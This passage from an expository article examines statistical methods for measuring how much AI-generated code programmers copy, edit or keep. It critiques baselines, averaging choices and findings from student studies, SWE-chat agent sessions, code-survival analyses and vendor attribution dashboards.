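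One baseline solution is also not enough. R, who independently wrote the same loop as the AI but with different variable names, scores 0.769. With R as the baseline instead of Q, P's corrected score is 0.50. Another unaided programmer might have called the total `s` and written exactly what P submitted, which would make the corrected score zero. The baseline should therefore be an average over many unaided solutions.

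The average unaided score is enough to estimate how much a group copied, but a claim about one person also requires knowing how much unaided scores vary. *Plagiarism deterrence for introductory programming* (Cohen, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which deals with copying between students, uses the similarities across a whole class to give each student a *p*-value for the independence of their work. A researcher could do something similar with AI output. If 6 out of 200 unaided solutions match the output at least as well as a user's code does, unaided code would match that well about 3% of the time.

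The average also treats all matches alike, although some are much harder to explain as coincidence. Simon and colleagues examined more than 150 submissions for an exercise on calculating the number of days between two dates in January or February. Most used simple arithmetic, but two built lists of the days and counted the entries. If an assistant had suggested the lists, finding them in a user's code would be better evidence of copying than a high overall score from the usual arithmetic.

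### Comparison with weight of advice

Weight of advice, the measure that researchers use for numerical estimates, has a similar formula:

(final − initial)/(advice − initial).

Someone who first guesses 100, sees an AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. For code, the three numbers can be similarities to the AI output: *b* for the user's draft, 1 for the AI output itself and *s* for the final code. The weight-of-advice formula then gives (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), so when the baseline is the user's own draft, the corrected score is a kind of weight of advice.

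The analogy is imperfect because programs, unlike numerical estimates, can differ in more than one dimension. A user's code can therefore become more similar to the AI's without the user taking anything from it. For example, if 20 tokens of a 40-token draft match a 40-token AI output and the user deletes the other 20 tokens from the draft, the user-side share rises from 50% to 100%. The corrected score is then 1, the same as if the user had replaced the whole draft with the AI's code. The output-side share stays at 50%, which gives a corrected score of 0. This is another reason to use the output-side share when the baseline is a draft.

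In a typical advice experiment, a person commits to an estimate and then gets one piece of advice. A programmer may get several outputs, some of them edited versions of the programmer's own draft, so there is no single piece of advice to put in the formula.

### Why the correction fails for very short tasks

As *b* approaches 1, the denominator 1 − *b* approaches zero, so small differences in either score have large effects on the corrected score. Raising *s* by 0.01 raises the corrected score by about 0.03 if *b* is 0.68, but by 0.25 if *b* is 0.96.

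Suppose an exercise asks for a function that doubles a number, and the assistant answers with `def double(x): return x * 2`. Four out of five unaided programmers write the same code and score 1. The fifth writes `2 * x` instead, so 8 of the 10 tokens match in order and the score is 0.8. The baseline is the average of the five scores, 0.96.

After correction, the first four programmers still score 1, as if they had pasted the answer, and the fifth scores (0.8 − 0.96)/0.04 = −4. The average is zero, which is correct for a group that copied nothing, but the individual scores are meaningless. Replacing negative scores with zero would make the average wrong too, by raising it to 0.8.

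Group averages are also unreliable if the baseline comes from a small sample. Suppose half of a large group pastes the assistant's answer and the other half writes the function unaided. Their average score is 0.98, and the corrected score should be 0.5. A researcher who estimates the baseline from ten unaided programmers will get a result that depends on how many of them happen to write `2 * x`:

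| Programmers who write `2 * x` | Chance of this | Baseline | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 11% | 1.00 | undefined |
| 1 of 10 | 27% | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 30% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 10 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.67 |

A larger sample makes the group estimate more stable, but it cannot show which individuals copied, because pasted and independent answers are often identical. Giving programmers more choices, as Pang and Vahid did by adding requirements, lowers the baseline. Their students' average marks hardly changed (98% before, 96% after), but the average time per exercise rose from 18 to 31 minutes.

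## Averaging copy ratios across people, and what user studies found

Studies usually calculate a copy ratio for each submission and then report an average. The result depends heavily on whether each submission or each line of code gets equal weight. Suppose one programmer submits 10 lines that all match the AI output, and another submits 90 lines, none of which match. The mean of their copy ratios is 50%, but the pooled ratio, which is total matching lines divided by total lines, is 10%.

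### Means and pooled ratios

For *N* users, let *f*ᵢ be the length of user *i*'s final code, *m*ᵢ the length of the matching part and *r*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ the user-side share. Then

mean of ratios = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ,

pooled ratio = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ / Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The pooled ratio is also an average of the users' ratios, but it weights each user by the length of their code. The difference between the two is

pooled ratio − mean of ratios = Cov(*f*, *r*)/*L*,

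where *L* is the average length and Cov(*f*, *r*) is the covariance between length and ratio. The covariance is negative when people with longer programs copy a smaller share. In the example it is −20 lines, and dividing by the average length of 50 lines gives −0.4.

A teacher who wants to know how much a typical student copied needs the mean of ratios, while a company that wants to know how much of its code came from an assistant needs the pooled ratio. The choice can reverse which of two assistants has the higher copy ratio. Suppose two programmers write programs of 10 and 90 lines. With the first assistant, each takes half of their code from it, so both averages are 50%. With the second, one takes all 10 lines and the other takes 18 of the 90, so the mean of ratios is 60% but the pooled ratio is 28%.

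Researchers also have to decide whether to weight each task or each person equally. If one student copies everything on nine tasks and another copies nothing on a single task, the mean over tasks is 90% and the mean over students is 50%.

People who never asked the assistant for anything have a user-side share of zero but no output-side share, because there was no output to keep. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, the average similarity of 63% covers only the 1,015 tasks on which learners used Codex. The same learners submitted another 367 tasks without it. If those count as zero, the average falls to about 46%, which describes all of the learners' work rather than only what they did with generated code once they had it.

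### Why ratios pile up at 0 and 1

The 63% average had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, which is very large for a score between 0 and 100%. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of μ have a standard deviation of at most √(μ(1 − μ)), reached only when every score is 0 or 1. For a mean of 0.63, that limit is 0.48. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the learners' scores, at 0.42, were closer to all-or-nothing than to an even spread.

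Kazemitabaar, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks*, analyzed the logs of the same 33 learners by hand and found four ways of working. After each task, the learners had to modify their program without Codex. The last column shows their scores on these modifications.

| How the learner wrote the program | Tasks | Score on the task | Score on the follow-up |
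|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole solution | 628 (46%) | 96% | 62% |
| Several prompts, one for each part | 82 (6%) | 76% | 55% |
| Some parts by hand, some from Codex | 252 (19%) | 77% | 73% |
| Entirely by hand | 398 (29%) | 63% | 73% |

Only the 19% of tasks in the third row would usually have ratios well away from 0 and 1.

Short exercises encourage this pattern because an assistant can return the whole solution at once, and a user has little reason to edit code that works. Codex solved 41 of the study's 45 tasks when the researchers gave it the unchanged task description. When an answer is bad, people may discard all of it. On 42 of the tasks in the last row, learners asked Codex for code and then used none of it. The interface probably contributed too, because it inserted Codex's code straight into the editor, so keeping the code took no effort.

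The matching method can add to the effect. A minimum match length turns many low ratios into zeros, and replacing names with placeholders makes a copy that differs only in its names count as a perfect match.

The follow-up scores don't establish that copying left learners less able to change their programs, because learners chose how to work on each task. They used Codex more on later topics (84% of the time on loops and arrays, against 48% on the basics), where programs were presumably also harder to modify. The original experiment included a group of 36 learners without Codex, which allows a fairer comparison. The learners with Codex scored slightly higher on the follow-up tasks (66% against 58%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

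### Several tasks by the same person

The 33 learners submitted about 42 tasks each, and they differed greatly in how often they submitted unmodified Codex output. Ten did so on fewer than 4 of the 45 tasks, while 14 did so on more than half. If every learner had been equally likely to do this on every task, nearly all of them would have done it on 9 to 21 tasks.

This means that 1,015 tasks are much weaker evidence than 1,015 people would be. A learner's thirtieth task adds little information if the first 29 already show that this learner copies everything. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect,

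1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. Here *m* is about 31. If ρ is 0.3, which seems plausible given how much the learners differed, the design effect is 10. The 95% confidence interval around the average of 63% then widens from ±2.6 to about ±8 percentage points, as if the study had about 100 independent tasks. Setting more exercises would hardly help, because with 33 learners the equivalent number of independent tasks can never exceed 33/0.3 = 110.

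The simplest remedy is to average each person's copy ratios across tasks, then treat each person as one data point. This also stops fast learners, who reach more of the later tasks, from counting more than slow ones. Researchers can instead get a confidence interval without averaging by person first, using a bootstrap that repeatedly draws people at random, each with all of their tasks, and recalculates the average. A mixed-effects regression can also account for some tasks being easier to hand over to the AI than others.

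### What to report besides the mean

Since so many ratios are near 0 or 1, a study should report the share of submissions at each end and the average of those in between. If a new interface raises the mean ratio from 50% to 60%, more people may be pasting whole answers, or people who used to take half of an answer may be taking a little more. A teacher would probably worry more about the first change, but the two means alone can't show whether it happened.

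"Near 1" needs a definition that suits the task and the measure. Rahe and Maalej chose a similarity above 90% because all the student submissions they reviewed above that level were clearly close to the chatbot's code. A histogram needs no threshold and takes up little space.

The median is a poor substitute for the mean here. If 51 of 100 people copy everything and 49 copy nothing, the median is 100%. If two of the 51 stop copying, the median drops to 0%.

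Readers also need to know how many people and submissions there were, how the study handled people who didn't use the assistant, and how much copy ratios varied from person to person. If program lengths vary a lot, they need the pooled ratio alongside the mean.

### Two similar averages from student studies

Rahe and Maalej found an average similarity of 0.65 on the first problem in their exercise and 0.66 on the second. They note that these figures fit the earlier average of 63% among the learners with Codex, but the agreement is probably a coincidence because the two studies used different measures and averaged different things.

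| | Learners with Codex | Students with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.63 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.26 and 0.29 |
| What the average covers | Final submissions, on tasks where the learner used Codex | Every attempt made after the chatbot had generated code |
| Measure | Jaccard similarity, line by line | Ratcliff-Obershelp similarity of function bodies |
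| How AI code reached the file | The interface inserted it | The student pasted or typed it |
| Correct AI solutions | 41 of 45 tasks, in the researchers' own test | 8.8% on the first problem, 76.9% on the second |

The most important difference is between final submissions and attempts. When every attempt counts equally, a student who needs 30 attempts has ten times the weight of one who needs three. Students made about 13 attempts at the first problem on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so the weights must have varied a lot. Copying may also have produced extra attempts. Rahe and Maalej describe a common cycle in which students submitted a wrong solution from the chatbot, asked for a fix and submitted another wrong one. An average over attempts gives the most weight to students caught in this cycle.

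The two measures also treat unrelated code differently. Rahe and Maalej's exercise had a small range of possible solutions, which would keep scores away from zero and may explain why the scores varied less than the Codex learners' did. A similarity of 0.65 could therefore mean less copying in one study than in the other.

Both studies collected code that could have served as a baseline, one from 14 students who never used the chatbot and the other from the 36 learners without Codex.

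Some of the Codex learners' similarity also came from their own code. Each request sent Codex the current contents of the editor, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that in 86 of 1,666 requests, Codex generated code that was already there. But the ratio also missed some of Codex's influence. In 26 cases, learners used the generated code only as an example for correcting or writing their own. One learner who couldn't get a loop to work asked Codex for code to "say hello 10 times", then used the result to fix the original loop by hand.

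### Sorting submissions by hand

A human reader can distinguish kinds of reuse that a similarity score combines. Rahe and Maalej got their figure of 54.3% for attempts that repeated the chatbot's code by sorting the changes between attempts by hand into five categories. In another 13.6% of cases, the student had adopted an approach from the chatbot's solution, in 11.1% the syntax of an example, and in 2.5% the advice in a written explanation. Together, these three categories make up about 27% of cases, in which the chatbot influenced the code without the student copying a whole solution. The remaining 18.5% had no visible connection to the chatbot.

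These percentages are consistent with a total of 81 changes, made by no more than 23 students, so a few students who copied often could have greatly affected the 54.3%. That figure is also not comparable with the 49% of tasks on which the Codex learners submitted generated code unmodified, because a student who renamed a variable in the chatbot's solution would still count as having copied it if the program behaved the same.

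*Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* gives each student a single label, which avoids the problem of repeated tasks. The students had one 50-minute class to complete a number-guessing game in Python, starting from a partly written program. They could use ChatGPT or any other chatbot. Of the 146 submissions that the researchers analyzed, they classified

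- 119 as direct copies of AI code,
- 6 as copies with minor changes, such as new variable names,
- 5 as AI code with noticeable fixes,
- 6 as AI code with substantial changes,
- 10 as independent work.

Students cluster even more at the two extremes here, with only 17 in between. The published percentages seem to be based on 148 students instead of 146, so the share of near-verbatim copies should be 85.6% (125 of 146), not 84.4%.

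That share may still overstate how common copying was in the class. Students had to submit a chat transcript with their program, and the researchers excluded 17 of the 163 students for missing files or not following the submission instructions. A student who didn't use the chatbot would have had no transcript. If none of the 17 had copied, the share would be 77%. The transcript requirement may also have led some students to use a chatbot who otherwise wouldn't have.

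Three of the researchers tested the categories on 20 transcripts. Their agreement was 0.43 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.87 by Gwet's AC1. Both measures discount agreement that could arise by chance, but alpha discounts much more when most items belong in one category. If 80% of submissions are direct copies, two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on at least 64% of them. The low alpha suggests that the researchers could not reliably agree on the exceptions. The finding that most students copied is reliable, but the counts of 5 or 6 in the middle categories are not, especially since one person labeled the full set.

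The label "direct copy" also covers different ways of working. Fifty-three students sent a single prompt and submitted the code they got back. The other direct copies came from longer conversations, in which some students repeated the same request while others reported errors or asked for particular features. A student who directed several rounds of repairs made more of the decisions than one who submitted the first answer, but both could end up with a program identical to the AI's.

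Students who submitted the answer to one request unchanged had a median assignment grade of 113 out of 130, compared with 103 for those who wrote independent code, though only ten students were in the second group. The two groups' grades for the whole course did not differ significantly.

### Copying as a measure of trust

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) used copying as a proxy for trust. Their 47 participants, most of them university students, worked on short programming tasks with security pitfalls. The researchers gave 33 of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on Codex and let everyone search the web. They then calculated the percentage of AI outputs that participants copied into their editor.

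| Task | Without security experience | With security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Open files in one directory only (Python) | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript and SQL) | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Format a number (C) | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the assistant's outputs, not of lines of code or people. Participants sent the assistant an average of 4.6 requests per task. If each had pasted exactly one answer per task, the rate would have been about 22%, close to the highest figures in the table. A rate of 5% could mean that few people trusted the answers, or that people needed many tries to get one worth pasting.

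The zeros for C illustrate why copying is an uncertain proxy for trust. Perry and colleagues attribute them partly to the difficulty of getting C code from the assistant, which often returned JavaScript or Go. Participants who didn't paste that code into a C program may still have trusted the assistant. Perry and colleagues also describe a participant who got a C function from the assistant and tested it without noticing an integer overflow and an undersized buffer, so at least one participant probably used the assistant's C code despite the zeros.

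They conclude that participants with security experience were less likely to copy on most tasks. The difference is large for the encryption and database tasks, only 0.3 percentage points for the directory task, and reversed for the signing task. With 33 people split into two groups, one or two frequent copiers could account for much of these differences.

Because counting pastes misses edited copies, Perry and colleagues also measured the edit distance between each participant's answer and the closest AI output. They report that 87% of the secure answers "required significant edits from users", and that the distances for less secure answers varied widely. They suggest that writing secure code with an assistant may require informed editing.

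But a large edit distance shows only that two texts differ. A participant could have written the secure answer from scratch or found it on the web instead of editing the assistant's output. The published results imply about 31 secure answers from participants with the assistant, so 87% is about 27 answers. Seven of the 31 were for the C task, for which the logs show no copying. Some of the 31 were secure but not correct, including four of the twelve for the database task.

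People who knew more about security may have written safer code and also needed the assistant's code less, so even if participants edited the AI's code, the edits may not be what made it secure. To show that editing helped, researchers would need to find a flaw in the AI output and the user's correction of it in a later version.

Perry and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much the assistant influenced an answer, so two of them watched the screen recordings and noted whether each security mistake came from the AI, the participant, the internet or some combination. For every type of mistake, the AI was involved at least as often as the participant. This is better evidence of influence than the copy rates or edit distances because it traces each mistake to its source, although it relies on the viewers' judgment.

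The random assignment supports a different claim, about the effect of having an assistant. On the database task, 36% of participants with the assistant wrote code that was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, compared with 7% of those without it (p = 0.041). Across all five tasks, the estimated effect on security was also negative but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Copying may not explain the whole effect. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched the web less and so missed the safer methods that others found there.

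### What made programmers copy more

Li and colleagues used similarity to test whether programmers adopt more of an AI's code when it includes comments. Each of the 173 programmers attempted one of five problems alone, then saw a ChatGPT solution either with or without comments. The researchers then regressed the single component that combines their four similarity scores on comments, expertise and the interaction between the two.

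Comments raised the similarity component by 0.336 (p = 0.027). Such components usually have a standard deviation of 1, so this would be about a third of a standard deviation. Judging from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.63, so the true effect could be tiny or quite large. Both the line comparison and JPlag ignore comments, so the increase doesn't simply reflect copied comments.

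There is a mistake in the reported test of the regression as a whole. Li and colleagues call the model significant but give its result as F(3,173) = 2.724, p = 0.46, which would be nowhere near significant. That F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, so the published figure has probably lost a zero. The same F value also gives the share of the variation in similarity that the model explains:

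*R*² = 3*F*/(3*F* + 173) = 0.045.

Comments and measured expertise therefore explained less than 5% of the differences between programmers. Some of the rest probably came from the problems, which ranged from easy to hard. The published models control for age, gender and attitudes to AI, but not for which problem a programmer had.

The models also don't control for how similar each person's solo draft was to the AI's code. If people were randomly assigned to versions, this doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups, because their drafts should have been about equally similar to the AI's code, but it does make the estimate less precise. For example, if draft similarity had a correlation of 0.6 with the similarity of the final code, controlling for it would shrink the standard error by about 20%.

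Li and colleagues generated the two versions of each solution with separate prompts, one asking for meaningful comments and one asking for none, so the code itself may have differed. If the commented version happened to be closer to what people write anyway, similarity would rise even if the comments had no effect. Comparing every draft with both versions could have helped to rule this out. Generating one commented solution and deleting its comments to make the second version would have avoided the problem.

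The exclusions are a smaller concern. Li and colleagues collected 251 responses and dropped 78, some because the participant had left full-screen mode and others because the code looked low-effort. They judged effort from the code participants submitted after seeing the AI's solution, so comments could have affected who remained in the sample.

A regression on average similarity also can't show whether more programmers copied whole solutions or programmers in general copied slightly more. Because the solutions were short, the scores may well have clustered near the lowest and highest values. The number of programmers in each group who submitted the AI's solution unchanged would be easier to interpret than a coefficient of 0.336.

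Expertise did not significantly affect similarity (coefficient −0.113, p = 0.253) or change the effect of comments. Li and colleagues conclude that comments matter regardless of expertise. But the confidence interval for expertise runs from about −0.31 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with experts copying noticeably less.

The experiment also gave experts little opportunity to show their expertise, since all of the AI's solutions were correct. An expert who recognizes a good solution may copy it as readily as a beginner who can't tell whether it is good. Perry and colleagues' assistant often produced insecure code, which gave people with security experience a reason to reject it, and they copied much less on two of the five tasks. In the 2026 journal version of the JavaScript study, Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to "function-level programming tasks".

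## Measuring retained code when an agent edits the files directly

When a coding agent edits files directly, its code stays unless someone removes it. If an agent adds 200 lines and the user commits 180 of them, the 20 missing lines are more informative than the rest because someone had a reason to change them. Studies of agents therefore look at what users delete, rewrite or tell the agent to redo.

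### Persistence of Copilot completions

GitHub was already measuring this for inline completions in 2022. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with logs that recorded whether each completion they accepted was still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. A completion counted as "mostly unchanged" if its Levenshtein distance from the accepted text was less than 33%, presumably of the text's length. By that rule, programmer P's copy of `sum_even` would count as mostly unchanged, since renaming `total` to `s` takes 15 edits in 64 characters, or 23%.

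| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Ten minutes after accepting completions, programmers had, on average, changed more than half of them, but had heavily changed only about a quarter. They made most of the edits in the first 30 seconds.

Ziegler and colleagues reasoned that accepting a completion and then having to delete it wastes a programmer's time twice, so persistence might be a better sign of usefulness than acceptance. They compared both with perceived productivity, which they measured by averaging each user's agreement with 12 statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." The share of shown completions that a user accepted had a correlation of 0.24 with perceived productivity. The correlation was 0.07 for the share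 of accepted completions that were mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, and zero for the share unchanged after ten minutes.

Ziegler and colleagues argue that a suggestion can be useful as a template even if the programmer then rewrites it. That seems plausible, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity, so acceptance wasn't a strong predictor either. The result also depends on the denominator. When they divided the number of persisting completions by the number shown instead of the number accepted, the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.23, presumably because that ratio is high mainly for people who accept a lot.

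### How SWE-chat records who wrote each line

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public data on agents. It covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public GitHub projects, with more than 229,000 prompts from 589 users. The sessions include the agents' tool calls, which are actions such as editing a file or running a command.

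The developers had opted in by installing a logging tool from a company called Entire. The tool records nothing until a developer turns it on for a repository. The developers are therefore early adopters willing to publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and around 69% used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code.

Danjou, in *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, explains how the tool separates the user's lines from the agent's:

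1. Each time the agent finishes a turn, the tool saves a snapshot of the project.
2. When the user sends the next prompt, the tool compares the files with that snapshot before the agent starts work. It attributes any differences to the user.
3. When the user commits the code, the tool adds up the lines from each side.

This avoids two problems with text matching. A user who independently writes the same line as an agent would still get credit for it, so there is no baseline overlap to subtract. If the agent rewrites a file but leaves most of the user's lines unchanged, those lines are still attributed to the user. But the tool can misattribute edits the user makes while the agent is still working.

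The counting rules also favor the agent slightly. In Danjou's example, the agent wrote 150 lines, and the user added 25 and modified 10. The tool reports the agent's share as 85.7%, which is 150/(150 + 25), so the ten modified lines don't lower it. If a user adds lines to a file and later removes some from the same file, the tool subtracts the removed lines from the user's additions first. A user who writes ten new lines and deletes ten of the agent's would therefore seem to have deleted none of the agent's code.

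Baumann and colleagues calculate a user-side share by dividing the agent's surviving lines by all committed lines. Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed code on average, but most sessions were far from that figure. In 41.1% of sessions, which Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding", the agent wrote over 99% of the committed lines, and in 25.0% it wrote none. If the 55.3% is an average over sessions, agents wrote about 42% of the code in the remaining third, the "collaborative" sessions.

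The agent may still have helped a lot in sessions where it wrote none of the committed code. Users asked it to explain code, find bugs or run version control commands, and its answers could have shaped the code they then wrote themselves. The share of vibe coding sessions rose from under 20% to over 50% over the eight months of data.

### Coding efficiency and code survival

Entire's percentage doesn't show how much code the agent wrote that never reached the commit. To measure this, Baumann and colleagues reconstructed each session from the version of the files before the agent started. They replayed the agent's edits in order and used Python's `difflib` after each one to find which lines had changed. Every line had a tag showing whether it came from the original file or the agent. They then checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit and calculated two output-side shares:

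coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent produced,

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines remaining after its last edit.

In a hypothetical session, an agent writes 100 lines. The user dislikes one function, so the agent replaces 20 of the lines with 20 new ones. It has now produced 120 lines, of which 100 remain. The user deletes 30 of these, edits another 10 and adds 10 new lines, then commits the result. The commit has 80 lines, of which 60 are exactly as the agent wrote them. Coding efficiency is 60/120 = 50%, and the code survival rate is 60/100 = 60%. The agent's share of the committed code is 60/80 = 75%.

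In the real sessions where the agent wrote at least some of the committed code, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the code survival rate was 65.4%. The ratio between the two implies that agents replaced about 9% of their own lines before the commit. Users deleted or left out another 29.8%. That leaves only about 2% of the lines, so users can't have edited many of them by hand and probably asked the agent to make changes instead.

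That makes the code survival rate a poor measure of how closely users check an agent's work. Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code because the user objected to it. A user who reads every function and makes the agent redo half of them can have a survival rate of 100%, the same as a user who commits the first version unread. Coding efficiency would be lower for the first user, but it also falls when an agent corrects its own mistakes without being asked.

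Some code that counts as discarded was useful. For example, removing a print statement that helped to find a bug lowers both rates. Baumann and colleagues were more concerned that users might have moved or rewritten the agent's code in ways that a line comparison would miss. They checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92, the code did not reappear in any form. In four it reappeared with few changes, and in four the committed code was somewhat similar. If all eight counted as kept, coding efficiency would rise by only about two percentage points.

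Missing sessions are a bigger problem. If a user gives up and throws away everything the agent wrote, there is no commit, so the session isn't in the data. If a tenth of all sessions ended like this, and agents wrote as much code per session in them as in the others, coding efficiency would be about 53% instead of 59.4%. The efficiency figures also cover only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match unambiguously to commits.

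Changes that agents make through shell commands may also cause errors. These commands make up more than 45% of agents' tool calls and include `sed`, which can edit text, and `gofmt`, which reformats code. If the replay covers only the agent's editing tools, a line that the agent wrote and then reformatted with `gofmt` could look like one that the user had changed. Git AI, another attribution tool, checks for changed lines after both shell commands and ordinary edits.

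Coding efficiency in SWE-chat rose from 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026, to 59.4% in September. The growth of vibe coding can't explain this rise by itself, because efficiency in September was well above 44.3% in collaborative sessions too. Agents may have improved, but the dataset also changed. The number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

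### Better output or less scrutiny

Users kept more of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything:

| Coding mode | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate | Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | not applicable | not applicable | 0.12 |
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 62.6% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 69.9% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues point out that retention may have been higher because the agent's code suited the task better or because users examined it less closely. Only the second explanation would suggest over-reliance, and the retention rates are consistent with both.

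Part of the difference may also come from how the modes are defined. A session doesn't count as vibe coding if the user edits more than 1% of the committed lines by hand, so that mode contains almost no sessions with many manual corrections. In the invented session, the agent wrote 75% of the commit, which makes the session collaborative. If the user had deleted the ten lines instead of editing them, and had added nothing, the commit would have contained only the agent's 60 lines. The survival rate would still be 60%, but the session would count as vibe coding.

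Users' objections are one sign that they scrutinize the agent's work. In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to what the agent had just done in about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The rate was about the same in all three modes, which is some evidence that people who leave all the coding to the agent still check the results.

However, a user can report that a button doesn't work without having read any code. Frequent pushback therefore shows that users paid attention to the program's behavior, but not necessarily that they would have noticed a security flaw or a badly organized file. The pushback labels are also imprecise. The language model that assigned them agreed with human labels 79% of the time when it only had to decide whether a prompt was pushback. If its errors were equally common in both directions, a real difference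 of ten percentage points between two modes would appear as about six.

Baumann and colleagues also found that vibe coding cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 for collaborative sessions. But the committed lines include those the user wrote, which incur no agent fees. If agents wrote 42% of the lines in collaborative sessions, the cost per 100 agent-written lines would be roughly $2.20, and most of the difference would disappear.

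### What the vulnerability rates measure

For the last column of the table, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security flaws, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the new findings in the files the commit changed. Vibe-coded commits had nearly four times as many new findings per line as commits with only human code. Users might have caught some of these problems if they had read the agents' code carefully, so the result fits the "less scrutiny" explanation.

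But nobody assigned users to a coding mode, and people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects. The mix of file types matters because Semgrep has different rules for each language. One rule accounts for 33% of the new findings. It flags automated workflows that refer to an outside component by a version label, because the component's owner can later move that label to different code. A project that sets up many such workflows will have more findings, whether a person or an AI writes them.

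Commit size may matter even more. The rate across all commits is 0.13, close to the human-only rate, so vibe-coded commits can have contributed at most about 6% of the added lines, although vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. Human-only commits must have contained far more lines. If some of them added large generated or imported files with few findings, that would lower the human-only rate even if the human-written code were no safer.

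The collaborative rate was 0.15, which is also lower than one would expect if the agent's lines were simply more dangerous. If agents wrote 42% of the lines in collaborative commits, and agent and human lines had the same rates there as in the other two modes, the collaborative rate would be about 0.27. Users who write part of the code themselves may be better at catching the agent's mistakes, or they may work on projects where Semgrep flags fewer problems.

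### Following code after the merge

Researchers can also follow an agent's code for months after it enters a project, but authorship becomes harder to trace because developers often combine or rewrite commits before merging them. Entire offers a command that labels each line of a file as AI or human, but it bases the label on the whole commit that introduced the line, so a line that the user edited by hand inside an AI commit still gets the AI label.

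Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, used labels for whole pull requests. They followed lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until someone changed the line or 2025 ended. To test the labels, they inspected 325 of the merged pull requests labeled as an agent's. The agent had made all of the substantive code changes in 67% of them, an agent and a human had both contributed in 22%, and a human had made all of the changes in 6%. (The rest were unclear.)

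They found that agents' code lasted somewhat longer than human code in the same projects when they weighted each pull request equally. The hazard ratio, which compares how likely the two kinds of line are to be changed at any given time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When they weighted each line equally instead, as a pooled ratio does, a few very large pull requests dominated the result, and the difference was not statistically significant.

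A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), reports 88 versions of the analysis. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the method affected the size of the difference between agent and human code but almost never its direction. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the conclusion depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three did when the analysis accounted for lines in the same project changing together.

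Survival over months also means something different from survival until the commit. A developer who deletes an agent's function before committing has probably decided against it, but someone who changes it three months later may be adding a feature, and may not be the person who accepted the code.

### How vendors calculate the share of code written by AI

Companies that sell or use coding assistants publish their own figures for how much code AI writes. Anthropic describes how it calculates the contribution metrics that it offers to organizations using Claude Code. When a developer merges a pull request on GitHub, the system

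1. extracts the lines that the pull request adds,
2. finds Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it,
3. standardizes spacing, quotation marks and capital letters, and
4. looks for matches between the added lines and Claude's output.

If a developer has changed the code by more than 20%, it no longer counts as Claude's. The system ignores lockfiles, generated files and test data, and it counts only lines with more than three characters, which excludes most lines that contain only brackets. It also leaves out work from before the 21-day window and work by people who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or another company's service.

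These exclusions lower the count, and Anthropic calls the metrics deliberately conservative, but matching by text can also raise the count. If Claude and a developer both write `return result` in the same file, the developer's line may count as Claude's. A session after the merge can't be the source of the merged code, so any match with it is a coincidence or Claude repeating existing code. The percentage of pull requests "with Claude Code" is even less conservative, because a pull request counts if a single line matches.

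For small edits, the result can depend on whether the 20% limit applies to the whole function or to each line. P's renamed variable changes about 19% of the characters in `sum_even`, counting single spaces between words. All six lines count as Claude's if the limit applies to the whole function, but only the three unchanged lines do if it applies to each line.

The same dashboard shows "lines of code accepted", which counts all the lines users accepted from Claude during their sessions, without subtracting lines deleted later. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* similarly count the lines that Copilot suggested, added or deleted. GitHub describes them only as a "directional" measure of output.

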